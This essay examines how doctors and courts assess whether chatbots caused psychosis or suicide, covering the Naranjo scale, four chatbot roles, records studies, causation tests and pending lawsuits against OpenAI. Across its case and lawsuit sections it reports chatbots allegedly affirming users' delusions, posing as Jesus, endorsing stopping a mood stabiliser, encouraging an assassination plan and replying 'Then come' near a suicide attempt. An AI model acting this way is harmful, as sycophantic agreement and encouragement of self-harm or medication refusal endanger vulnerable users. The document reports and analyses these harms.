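Doctors face the same problem whenever a patient on several drugs has a bad reaction. Many use the Naranjo scale, which dates from 1981 and consists of ten scored questions about the suspected drug. The drug counts as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable one at 5 to 8, a possible one at 1 to 4, and a doubtful one at 0 or less.

*Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* (Hariri, 2026) describes a 27-year-old soldier who became psychotic about three and a half months into treatment with cycloserine and other drugs. His score on a psychiatric rating scale fell from 52 at his first assessment to 25 several weeks later, two days after doctors stopped cycloserine. However, the doctors had also been raising his dose of an antipsychotic since the first assessment.

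The table gives the points for his case, followed by an illustrative scoring of two suspects in Ms. A's case, which Pierre and colleagues did not score:

| Question | Yes / no | Cycloserine | Ms. A: ChatGPT | Ms. A: methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the reaction follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after withdrawal? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
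| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 / −1 | 0 (not tried) | +2 | +2 |
| Could other causes explain it alone? | −1 / +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had a similar drug caused it before? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
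| **Total** | | **4, possible** | **5, probable** | **6, probable** |

Both of Ms. A's suspected causes score as "probable" on the scale, based on the same two episodes. A suspected cause earns points for withdrawal and re-exposure even if other things changed at the same time, and loses only one point for alternative causes. If we treat re-exposure as untested because so much else changed, both suspected causes drop to "possible".

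A single judgement can matter as much in the cycloserine case. Hariri notes that answering "no" to the question about other causes would have raised the score from 4 ("possible") to 7 ("probable"). The article's abstract gives the score as 5, which it still calls "possible". The scale makes a doctor's reasoning easier to check, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

The questions about timing, withdrawal, re-exposure and other causes apply to chatbots fairly directly. The question about similar drugs could become a question about earlier reactions to other chatbots. Logs can show how the "dose" of messages varied, but patients choose their own dose and may chat more because they are getting worse. A placebo chatbot is hard to imagine, and nobody knows of a toxic number of messages. Re-exposure is also less clear than with a drug, because Ms. A went back to a different model, whereas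 methylphenidate is the same substance each time.

How much a doctor can learn from withdrawal depends on what else happens that week. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a chatbot is or isn't sustaining a patient's delusions. If it is, he has a 60% chance of improving within two weeks of giving it up, and if it isn't, he has a 20% chance. An improvement then triples the odds that the chatbot was sustaining them:

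0.60 / 0.20 = 3, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%

If he starts an antipsychotic on the same day, he will probably improve either way. Say the chances are 90% and 80%:

0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, which raises the probability from 50% to 53%

In most published cases, the patient improved after chatbot use and treatment changed together. Noah's patient cut down on the chatbot as he began injections of his antipsychotic, and he recovered over the next three months, so it's unclear which change helped. Shah and Morrin's patient had a care plan that combined "no ChatGPT" with medication, sleep treatment and psychological therapy. He later refused the antipsychotic and kept improving, which suggests that he no longer needed it. But he was still avoiding drugs as well as limiting his use of chatbots, so his recovery doesn't isolate the effect of limiting chatbots either.

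If a patient stays ill after giving up the chatbot, the chatbot could still have been a cause. It could have helped to start a psychosis that then continued without it, just as repairing the short-circuit in Mackie's example doesn't put out the fire.

### Four roles a chatbot could play

The psychiatrist's opinion should also specify what the chatbot did. The website of the Division of Digital Psychiatry, a research group at a Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston, summarises four roles that Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (2026). Each label implies something different about how the patient would have fared without the chatbot:

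| Role | What it means | Without the chatbot, the patient would probably have been |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | It precipitates new symptoms in a previously healthy person | Well, at least for longer |
| Amplifier | It worsens existing psychiatric symptoms | Ill, but less so |
| Coauthor | It takes part in developing a harmful narrative | Less likely to develop that narrative or act on it |
| Object | It becomes the focus of a delusion | Possibly just as ill, with a delusion about something else |

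One chatbot could play several of these roles for the same person. In the example for the coauthor role, a man broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after an AI companion had encouraged his plan to kill the queen. This encouragement does not establish whether the companion also worsened an illness. The object role describes only what a delusion is about, so a chatbot can have that role without having affected the illness.

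In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) applied these categories to records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 for words related to AI, and kept patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Of 215,712 patients, they judged that 28 (0.013%) had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis. Another 17 had used one neutrally, for instance to look up recipes, and 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use.

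Among the 28 whose psychosis had worsened, the chatbot was an amplifier for 18, an object for six, a catalyst for three and a coauthor for none. The remaining case fitted no role. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in the other two groups.

Those 17 patients should not all be read as people whom chatbots had made ill. Only ten patients were not classed as amplifier cases, so at least seven of the 17 must have been. A first episode can build up over months before anyone diagnoses it, and a chatbot can worsen it during that time. Of the 28 patients in the group, 25 had also taken psychiatric medication before. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis may leave people particularly vulnerable to chatbots, which fits these numbers better than the idea that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic.

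Two raters assigned the roles and agreed 83.3% of the time, with a third settling disagreements. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most cases received the same label. If both raters had handed out labels at random in the final proportions, they would have agreed about 47% of the time. A common statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

kappa = (0.833 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.68

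The raters agreed fairly well, but that doesn't show their labels were accurate. Whenever two raters choose different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy can't be above 91.7%. It could be far lower, because both could choose the same wrong label. Suppose a doctor writes that a man's suspicions grew after he began consulting ChatGPT, but doesn't know that he had stopped his medication a week earlier. Both raters read the note and choose "amplifier", and neither can find out that the missed medication was enough to explain the change. Checking their accuracy would require knowing how the man would have fared without ChatGPT.

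### Which patients the records contain

A harmful conversation appears in a medical record only if the user sees a clinician who learns about it and writes it down. Cases missed at these steps can distort comparisons between groups as well as totals. For example, if chatbots worsened psychosis in 34 first-episode patients and 110 others, staff looking for the trigger of a new illness might record chatbot use for half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. The records would then contain 17 first-episode patients and 11 others.

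Those are the numbers at Vanderbilt, though nobody knows whether this happened there. The neutral group is some evidence that staff didn't simply ask first-episode patients more questions about AI. If they had, that group should also have contained many first-episode patients, but it contained three out of 17. Staff might still have been quicker to call chatbot use harmful when a patient had no earlier illness to explain the symptoms.

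Timing is also hard to interpret. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of the 28 interactions were documented after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, in a bit more than half of the study period. GPT-4o's sycophancy could explain this, but so could the growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness of it. Bergson and colleagues also write that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimate of signs of psychosis or mania among its users. The similarity means little, since their figure is based on patients whose doctors described harmful use over three years, and OpenAI's is based on users flagged in a single week.

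In an earlier Danish study, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients. For 38 patients, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, most often involving delusions. The criteria included cases where the chatbot was only the object of a delusion, so chatbot use may not have harmed some of the 38. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

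Staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so neither number gives a rate, and comparing 38 with 32 doesn't show whether harm was more common than benefit. Mentions of harmful use rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. He also expects that many more cases went undetected.

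### Whether chatbots can cause psychosis at all

A doctor's opinion about one patient depends partly on evidence of what chatbots can do to people in general, just as Hariri could rely on decades of reports about cycloserine. To judge whether an exposure can cause an outcome, epidemiologists often use nine considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. He didn't mean them as a checklist, and the only indispensable one is that the exposure must come before the outcome.

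Even that is difficult to establish here. Heavy use could be an early symptom of the illness, as *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that an existing vulnerability could also lead to heavy use, which then makes the illness worse.

Two other considerations are the strength of the association and whether risk increases with exposure. Measuring the strength would require rates of new psychosis among users and comparable non-users, which case reports can't provide. Many reported cases involve extremely long conversations, but this may be because people who are already ill write more.

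The consistency across published reports is weaker evidence than it first appears. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, reviewed 35 sources and repeatedly found earlier psychiatric problems, substance use, disturbed sleep and prolonged chatting. However, the sources include opinion articles and a review of media reports, so they are not 35 independent patients. The pattern may also recur because doctors and journalists are most likely to write up cases that fit it.

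Augustin and colleagues hypothesise an "amplification spiral" in which a chatbot mirrors the user's language, generates material tailored to his personal history and ideas, and agrees with him instead of testing his beliefs against reality. This mechanism is plausible, and chat logs contain all three behaviours, but nobody has shown that together they produce delusions in a healthy person.

Analogies can be used to argue either for or against the idea that a chatbot can cause psychosis. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* calls the phenomenon "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology", though it accepts that a chatbot can collude with a delusion more easily than older media could. Few people would argue that television causes psychosis just because some patients believe it is talking to them. But psychiatrists have long described *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one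 person takes on another's delusion. If a human companion can pass on a delusion, a chatbot might too.

Hill also gave weight to experiments. Researchers have randomised how chatbots behave and measured people's loneliness and attachment, but they haven't randomly exposed people to a suspected cause of psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or exacerbate psychosis.

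That seems right for new illness. The case that a chatbot worsened an existing illness is stronger, because it doesn't depend only on the spiral. Chatbots have advised psychotic patients against taking their medication, and missing antipsychotic doses is a well-established cause of relapse. But a doctor would still have to show that a particular patient took the advice and wouldn't have stopped the medication anyway.

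### Where psychiatrists disagree

John Torous, who treats psychosis and helped propose the four roles, expected a wave of AI-related cases in his clinic, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). He is comfortable saying that AI as a catalyst of psychosis is "very rare", and thinks it more often acts as an amplifier, coauthor or object. He warns that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts.

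Torous asks what would happen if someone took the chatbot away. A person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers would probably develop schizophrenia anyway. The chatbot is an amplifier for a patient who was managing an established illness well until a fake romance with it kept him up all night. It is a catalyst only if a person fell ill after using it and was unlikely to have fallen ill otherwise.

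Torous, with Matcheri Keshavan and Walid Yassin, also left the question open in the title of their article, *Do generative AI chatbots increase psychosis risk?* (Keshavan, Torous and Yassin, 2026). Doctors can still act while the cause is uncertain. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite that article when they recommend that doctors set limits on chatbot use and help patients restore their sleep.

Østergaard is more worried. He told Aarhus University that "we now know enough to say" that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, though he agrees that causation is difficult to prove. Hamilton Morrin, Shah's co-author, shares his concern. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) write in *Delusions by design?* that chatbots "appear to amplify psychotic thinking". But the group concedes, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), that nobody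 can yet tell which people in the reported cases already had risk factors for psychosis.

The two sides are fairly close on the worsening of existing illness but differ more over new illness. Pierre and colleagues present Ms. A's case as evidence that new-onset psychosis can emerge during immersive chatbot use, but they acknowledge that the chatbot's role might be more coincidental than causal. Torous thinks such cases are possible but very hard to prove.

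Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Ms. A had never been psychotic, so she could be a catalyst case under the definition Torous gave the Harvard Gazette, which requires that the patient has had no previous psychotic illness. But she had depression and anxiety, so she probably couldn't be one under the published definition, which requires a previously healthy person. Definitions of the amplifier role also differ. Torous reserved it in the interview for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* applies it to prodromal symptoms, the early signs that can precede a first episode. Two psychiatrists could therefore agree on what happened to a patient with prodromal symptoms, while one counts him as newly ill and the other as already ill.

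Part of the remaining difference between Torous and Østergaard is in who comes to their attention. Torous sees the people who reach emergency departments and clinics. Østergaard has received numerous inquiries since 2023 from chatbot users and especially their relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Few cases in clinics could mean that chatbots rarely make people psychotic, or that doctors rarely ask about chatbots. Vanderbilt's three catalyst cases are consistent with either explanation. To find out which is right, clinics would have to ask every new patient about chatbots, and researchers would have to follow users who never come to a clinic.

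### Experiments on one person

A doctor can sometimes test a suspected cause rather than wait for events. In a *single-case experiment*, one person repeatedly stops and resumes the suspected cause on a schedule set in advance. Suppose a man thinks that talking to a chatbot late at night is ruining his sleep. He agrees to a ten-week test, divided into five pairs of weeks. In each pair, a coin toss decides which week he avoids the chatbot after 10 p.m., and a wristband records how long he sleeps.

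If the chatbot makes no difference, he is equally likely to sleep longer in either week of a pair. The chance that he sleeps longer in the chatbot-free week of all five pairs is:

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

With only one pair, the chance would be 50%. Ms. A stopped and resumed using the chatbot only once, without random assignment to separate its effects from those of her medication or her flight.

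The method works best for effects that appear and fade quickly, such as changes in sleep, daily mood or compulsive checking, in someone whose condition is otherwise fairly stable. It is poorly suited to delusions, because those encouraged by the chatbot can persist into the weeks without it. The man's other treatment should stay the same throughout. If he spends the free hours watching videos in bed, the experiment compares using the chatbot with watching videos. The experiment can show how the chatbot affects him now, but not why he had a breakdown last spring.

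Stopping a chatbot for a while is usually easy to justify if the patient agrees and has other support. Stopping it against his will is more serious. Shah and Morrin treated their patient's ban as a restriction of his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They considered it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about his chatbot use and the ban was temporary and regularly reviewed. Once he had recovered enough to decide for himself, it continued with his consent. The ban was meant to treat him, and his doctors didn't withhold other treatment to isolate its effect. It would be wrong to delay an antipsychotic for that purpose.

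Deliberately re-exposing someone who has been psychotic is much harder to defend. A relapse could put the patient back in hospital or endanger her life, and her doctor can advise her to avoid chatbots without first proving that one made her ill. Many patients will go back to chatbots anyway, as Ms. A did, and doctors can prepare by keeping a daily record of sleep, medication and chatbot use. Such a record from the weeks before Ms. A's relapse could have shown her doctors whether the delusions began to return while she was chatting heavily and sleeping well, or only after she had lost sleep.

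## How courts decide whether a chatbot caused harm

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 July 2026. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT worsened a manic episode and pushed him to attempt suicide. In October 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* described a suit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man. He alleges that ChatGPT's encouragement and advice about his medication put him in hospital. No jury has yet heard either case.

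A jury has to reach a verdict even though it can't observe how either man would have fared without ChatGPT, so one side bears the burden of proof. In a US civil case, the plaintiff must usually show that each part of his claim is more likely true than not.

Injury and causation are separate parts of a legal claim. Lines's hospital records could show that he overdosed, could no longer breathe on his own and spent almost two weeks in hospital. OpenAI could accept all of that and still deny that ChatGPT caused it.

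In cases about drugs and chemicals, US courts often require proof of both general and specific causation, as in the Lipitor litigation. It isn't settled whether they will treat chatbots the same way. If a man's friend talks him into stopping his medication, nobody asks for a study of whether friends can do that. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, 2026), the psychiatrist Joe Pierre recalls *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for encouraging a friend's suicide. The court based its decision on what she had told him and what he did next, not on statistics about text messages. A chatbot company has good reason to prefer the comparison with a drug, because the plaintiff would then need research that barely exists.

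### But-for cause and substantial factor

Under the *but-for test*, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The law requires jurors to imagine what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly, which usually means imagining a safer ChatGPT rather than a world without ChatGPT.

The comparator therefore depends on what the plaintiff says the company did wrong. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), his lawyers make several claims, two of which ask for quite different comparisons:

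| Claim | What jurors would have to imagine | A likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | A ChatGPT that ended conversations about self-harm and did not pose as Jesus | He was already manic, and might have become suicidal anyway |
| Failure to warn | The same ChatGPT, with clear warnings about dependency and the risks to vulnerable users | He might have ignored them |

The reply about warnings has some support in the chats. On 22 March 2025, Lines wrote to ChatGPT, "This is GPT manipulation", so for a moment he knew what a warning would have told him. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT then tried to persuade him that it was real. They also argue that warnings would have prompted his family and friends to monitor his use. That may be the better argument, since his family and friends weren't deluded.

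California, where both men sued, uses the *substantial factor* test. The state's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. It doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases, though, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the test usually includes the but-for test. The main exception is that California law can count both of two causes when each would have been enough alone, like the lightning and the cigarette in Mackie's barn.

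An earlier diagnosis is not a complete defence. California jurors cannot award damages for a condition the plaintiff already had, but they can award damages for any worsening the chatbot caused. A company also cannot escape liability on the grounds that a healthier person would have been harmed less.

If jurors think the plaintiff was partly at fault, they can reduce his damages by a percentage that reflects how much each side is to blame. They are judging conduct, not estimating how much of the harm each side caused.

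### What Lines would have to prove

Lines suffered a traumatic brain injury in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. He began using ChatGPT in 2023 for things like recipes and powerlifting advice. By early 2025 he was asking it about scripture, though he had not been religious. On 10 February he had a manic episode on a flight, which the crew diverted to Denver. On 1 March he told GPT-4o he believed he was "the son of man".

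His lawyers allege that GPT-4o repeatedly confirmed this belief, described the incident on the plane as "a sign, a summons", and wrote as if it were Jesus. He overdosed in late March. The lawyers allege that shortly before the overdose, GPT-4o told him that his absence would "shift nothing but the surface".

Since the flight came before most of the conversations in the complaint, Lines has a much stronger case that ChatGPT prolonged or worsened his mania than that ChatGPT started it. The complaint is not entirely consistent about this. In one passage, his lawyers call GPT-4o the "accelerant" of his suicide attempt, which suggests that something else started the crisis. In another, they write that proper warnings would have prevented the reliance that "ignited" it.

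Lines would need evidence of how the episode would probably have gone after the flight without ChatGPT. Manic episodes can last for months without treatment, so records of his earlier episodes would help, as would evidence of whether he was sleeping and taking his medication in March. His claim would be stronger if earlier episodes had ended within days once he saw a doctor, and this time he asked ChatGPT instead. If he had previously been manic for weeks without using a chatbot, that would support OpenAI's case.

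The overdose is a separate outcome, and the transcript is more direct evidence about it because he was telling ChatGPT what he was doing as he did it. The order of the messages matters a great deal here, but the complaint is inconsistent about that too. When he wrote that he wanted to "come home", GPT-4o allegedly replied, "Then come." The complaint's introduction seems to place this exchange on 28 March, near the overdose, while its detailed chronology dates it to 23 March.

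OpenAI would probably argue that Lines chatted so much because he was manic. In the interview with Frances, the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects this to be chatbot companies' first line of defence. Even if mania did cause the heavy chatting, the chats could still have made the mania worse, for instance by depriving him of sleep, as his lawyers allege.

### What Rosenthal would have to prove

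Rosenthal had been diagnosed with ADHD and had experienced depression and what CBS News calls "bipolar behavior" before he started using ChatGPT in June 2025. His lawyers explicitly claim but-for causation, writing that if ChatGPT had not given him "repeated encouragement and constant praise" and overridden his reluctance, his mental health would not have spiralled and he would not have been involuntarily admitted to a psychiatric facility.

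Part of his case rests on a longer chain of causes than Lines's. ChatGPT's advice must have changed which drugs he took, the change must have destabilised him, and that must have put him in hospital. Suppose jurors think each link is 75% likely, given the ones before it:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42

A chain of causation can be less likely than not even when each link is probable, because the probabilities of the links multiply. Jurors rarely do this multiplication, but a good defence lawyer will challenge every link.

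The middle link has the best scientific support, because psychiatrists know much more about the effects of stopping mood stabilisers than about the effects of talking to chatbots. A blood test from his admission could also show whether he had been taking the drug. Rosenthal may therefore not have to prove that conversation alone can destabilise someone.

The first link looks weaker because he had reportedly told ChatGPT that he wasn't going to take his new mood stabiliser before it replied that he had "every right" to stop and offered to help him come off it. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT went along with a decision he had already made. But people can change their minds after announcing a decision, so the proper comparison is with what he would have done if ChatGPT had told him to call his doctor. His lawyers concede that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. If he ignored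 that advice, OpenAI can say he would have ignored it every time, but if he followed it, his lawyers can say that ChatGPT influenced what he took.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

An *intervening cause* is an event that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If a court decides that the event is a *superseding cause*, the defendant is not liable, even if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they regarded it as the person's own deliberate act.

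Suicide does not always break the chain of causation. A hospital that has taken charge of a suicidal patient can be liable for failing to protect him. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court treated a suicide following a defendant's negligence as breaking the chain only if the person could still control what they were doing, not if the negligence had left them with an uncontrollable impulse. If the defendant had intended to cause serious mental distress, it was enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Foreseeability can also matter. If a company was negligent because it failed to guard against suicide, it would be odd to excuse the company because someone attempted it.

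A plaintiff's serious illness both helps and hurts the case. The more ill Lines was in March 2025, the easier it is to argue that his overdose was not a free choice, but the more plausible it is that he would have attempted suicide without ChatGPT.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026 after his suicide. IT-Online reports that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His family therefore has fewer other possible causes to argue against, but OpenAI may find it easier to call his death a deliberate act. It could also argue that teenagers sometimes hide their distress.

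In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), Mathias's father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written on the back of a painting about a "flourishing mind" that suffers. The shared wording suggests that the conversations affected how he thought about suffering, if he wasn't already using the phrase. It is weaker evidence about why he died.

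OpenAI has already used a related defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT.

Each harm also needs its own causal argument. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and her estate sued in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let both suits continue in April 2026, partly because ChatGPT could have caused one death without necessarily causing the other. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either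 death.

### When an expert may testify about the cause

Jurors will hear psychiatrists on both sides. Simpson thinks they will find it fairly straightforward to assess symptoms and reach a diagnosis, but harder to testify about causation, because there is so little research on how chatbots affect people.

A judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert's opinion. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) lists factors a judge may consider, such as whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether other scientists accept it.

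California's leading case, *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012), requires judges to exclude expert opinions that are speculative, that rest on material experts could not reasonably rely on, or that don't follow from the material they rest on. Judges are not supposed to choose between competing opinions that pass this test. An expert on medical causation must also think it more likely than not that the alleged cause produced the harm, a standard lawyers call *reasonable medical probability*.

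Since 2024, California has applied the same standard to a defence expert who proposes a different cause. The expert can tell jurors that Lines's overdose resulted from his bipolar disorder alone only if the expert considers that more likely than not. But the expert can still testify that nobody can determine the cause to that standard. OpenAI may find this second argument more useful, since the company doesn't have to prove what caused the overdose.

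Experts often judge what caused a particular patient's illness by *differential etiology*. They "rule in" every cause that could have produced the illness, then "rule out" the less likely ones using the patient's history and test results. For Rosenthal, the list might include an existing mood disorder, a stimulant, a missed mood stabiliser, lost sleep and ChatGPT. Psychiatrists ordinarily reason in a similar way. However, an expert witness may have to defend a specific cause under cross-examination, while a doctor can treat a patient without naming one.

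Ruling out other causes cannot establish general causation, because an expert first needs a reason to put ChatGPT on the list of possible causes. The method is also difficult to apply when many cases of an illness have no known cause, as with psychosis. If an expert eliminates drugs, infection and lost sleep, the cause could still be either ChatGPT or something nobody has identified.

California courts don't require certainty about what caused an injury. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), which concerned a diabetes drug and bladder cancer, the trial judge struck out an expert's opinion partly because the expert hadn't ruled out other causes. The appeal court reversed this, holding that the bare possibility of another cause was not enough to exclude the opinion. Lines's bipolar disorder, however, is much more than a bare possibility. His expert probably shouldn't try to rule it out, because the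 claim is that ChatGPT and the disorder acted together.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an expert may testify that a chatbot caused someone's psychosis or suicide, though trial courts don't publish all their rulings. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* got past an early attempt to dismiss it in 2025 but settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and does not test the evidence for them.

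The San Francisco court handling many of the suits against OpenAI may be among the first to face the issue. It coordinated twelve cases in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

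### The social media trials

The nearest precedent is a Los Angeles trial in which a young woman argued that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026, jurors found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million.

In *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, Frances interviewed the lawyer Dov Grunschlag about how companies defend such cases. He expected them to dispute that social media, rather than personal choice, causes addiction in general, and then to look for other causes in each plaintiff's life. The first argument concerns general causation and the second concerns specific causation. At the Los Angeles trial, Meta's lawyers pointed to the plaintiff's difficult home life. Jurors could find for her even if they thought her family contributed to her problems, as long as they decided that the platforms were also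 a substantial factor.

The verdict shows that a jury can be persuaded of a psychological injury that has several plausible causes. It provides little evidence about whether chatbots cause psychosis, and it doesn't bind other courts. Researchers have studied social media for much longer than chatbots, so experts in that trial had more research to rely on than experts in a chatbot trial would.

In a New Mexico case the same month, jurors found that Meta had concealed risks to children, and the company faced a $375 million penalty under the state's consumer protection law. The state did not have to show that a platform had made a particular child ill. Kentucky has sued Character.AI's developer for unfair and deceptive practices, and such a claim could also succeed without proof of what caused one user's breakdown.

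### Why lawyers look for a doubled risk

When good studies exist, lawyers sometimes turn a risk ratio into a probability that the exposure caused one person's illness. Suppose that 20 in 10,000 people would become psychotic over some period without a chatbot, and that chatbot use raises this to 30 or to 40:

| | Risk ratio of 1.5 | Risk ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without the chatbot | 20 | 20 |
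| Cases with the chatbot | 30 | 40 |
| Extra cases | 10 | 20 |
| Extra cases as a share of all cases among users | 10/30 = 33% | 20/40 = 50% |

Write R₁ for the risk with the chatbot and R₀ for the risk without it. The share of users' cases that are extra is:

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = 1 − R₀/R₁ = 1 − 1/RR

If we know nothing that distinguishes one ill user from the others, this share seems to be his *probability of causation*, meaning the probability that the chatbot caused his illness. It is 50% at a risk ratio of 2, so the ratio must be above 2 for the chatbot to be more likely than not the cause. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning under California law when *Daubert* returned to it in 1995. The court required evidence that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

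The formula holds only if the risk ratio reflects causation rather than confounding or reverse causation. The plaintiff must also resemble the people in the study, including in how much he used the chatbot, and the chatbot must not have hastened or prevented any cases that would have occurred without it.

Sander Greenland and James Robins objected to this last assumption in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), because an exposure can make someone ill sooner than they otherwise would have been. Suppose the risk ratio is 1.5 and 30 users become ill, including 8 who would have become ill later in the study anyway but became ill two years earlier because of the chatbot. The formula counts only the 10 extra cases, but the chatbot contributed to 18 of the 30, or 60%.

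Prevented cases can have the same effect. If the chatbot protected 8 of the 20 people who would have become psychotic without it, only 12 of the 30 cases among users would have happened anyway. The chatbot caused the other 18, which is again 60%. The risk ratio is 1.5 in both examples, so even a perfect estimate of 1.5 shows only that the probability of causation is at least 33%, not that the chatbot probably wasn't the cause.

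Nobody has a reliable risk ratio for chatbots and psychosis to put into the formula. The survey by Buck and Maheux gives a ratio of 1.83, but a single survey can't establish the cause, and this one didn't measure new illness. The 45% probability calculated from that ratio would therefore be meaningless.

Without a usable ratio, neither side can calculate a probability. A plaintiff can't show that the risk has doubled, and a company can't cite the lack of studies as evidence that it hasn't. But the plaintiff carries the burden of proof, so he will lose if the judge insists on epidemiological evidence, even if the chatbot did harm him. A jury may get to decide if the judge accepts an opinion based on medical records and transcripts instead.

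### A European ban that covers likely harm

Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't require harm to have happened. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, under the same standard of harm.

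The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these bans call for a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the significant harm that resulted or is reasonably likely to result. Significant harm can be psychological. The guidelines aren't binding, and courts may interpret the law differently.

"Plausible" is a lower standard than "more likely than not", but the legal test still depends on whether the person would have made the same decision without the chatbot. If a chatbot encouraged a man to stop a medicine he had already given up, it didn't cause that decision. A regulator, however, can ask what a technique is likely to do to users in general, without explaining one man's breakdown afterwards. Randomised trials suit that question much better than they suit Lines's or Rosenthal's. Their results wouldn't necessarily support a ban, since Kirk and colleagues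 detected no effect of a warmer chatbot on emotional health.

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine does not compensate a user who has been hurt, so it doesn't replace a lawsuit.
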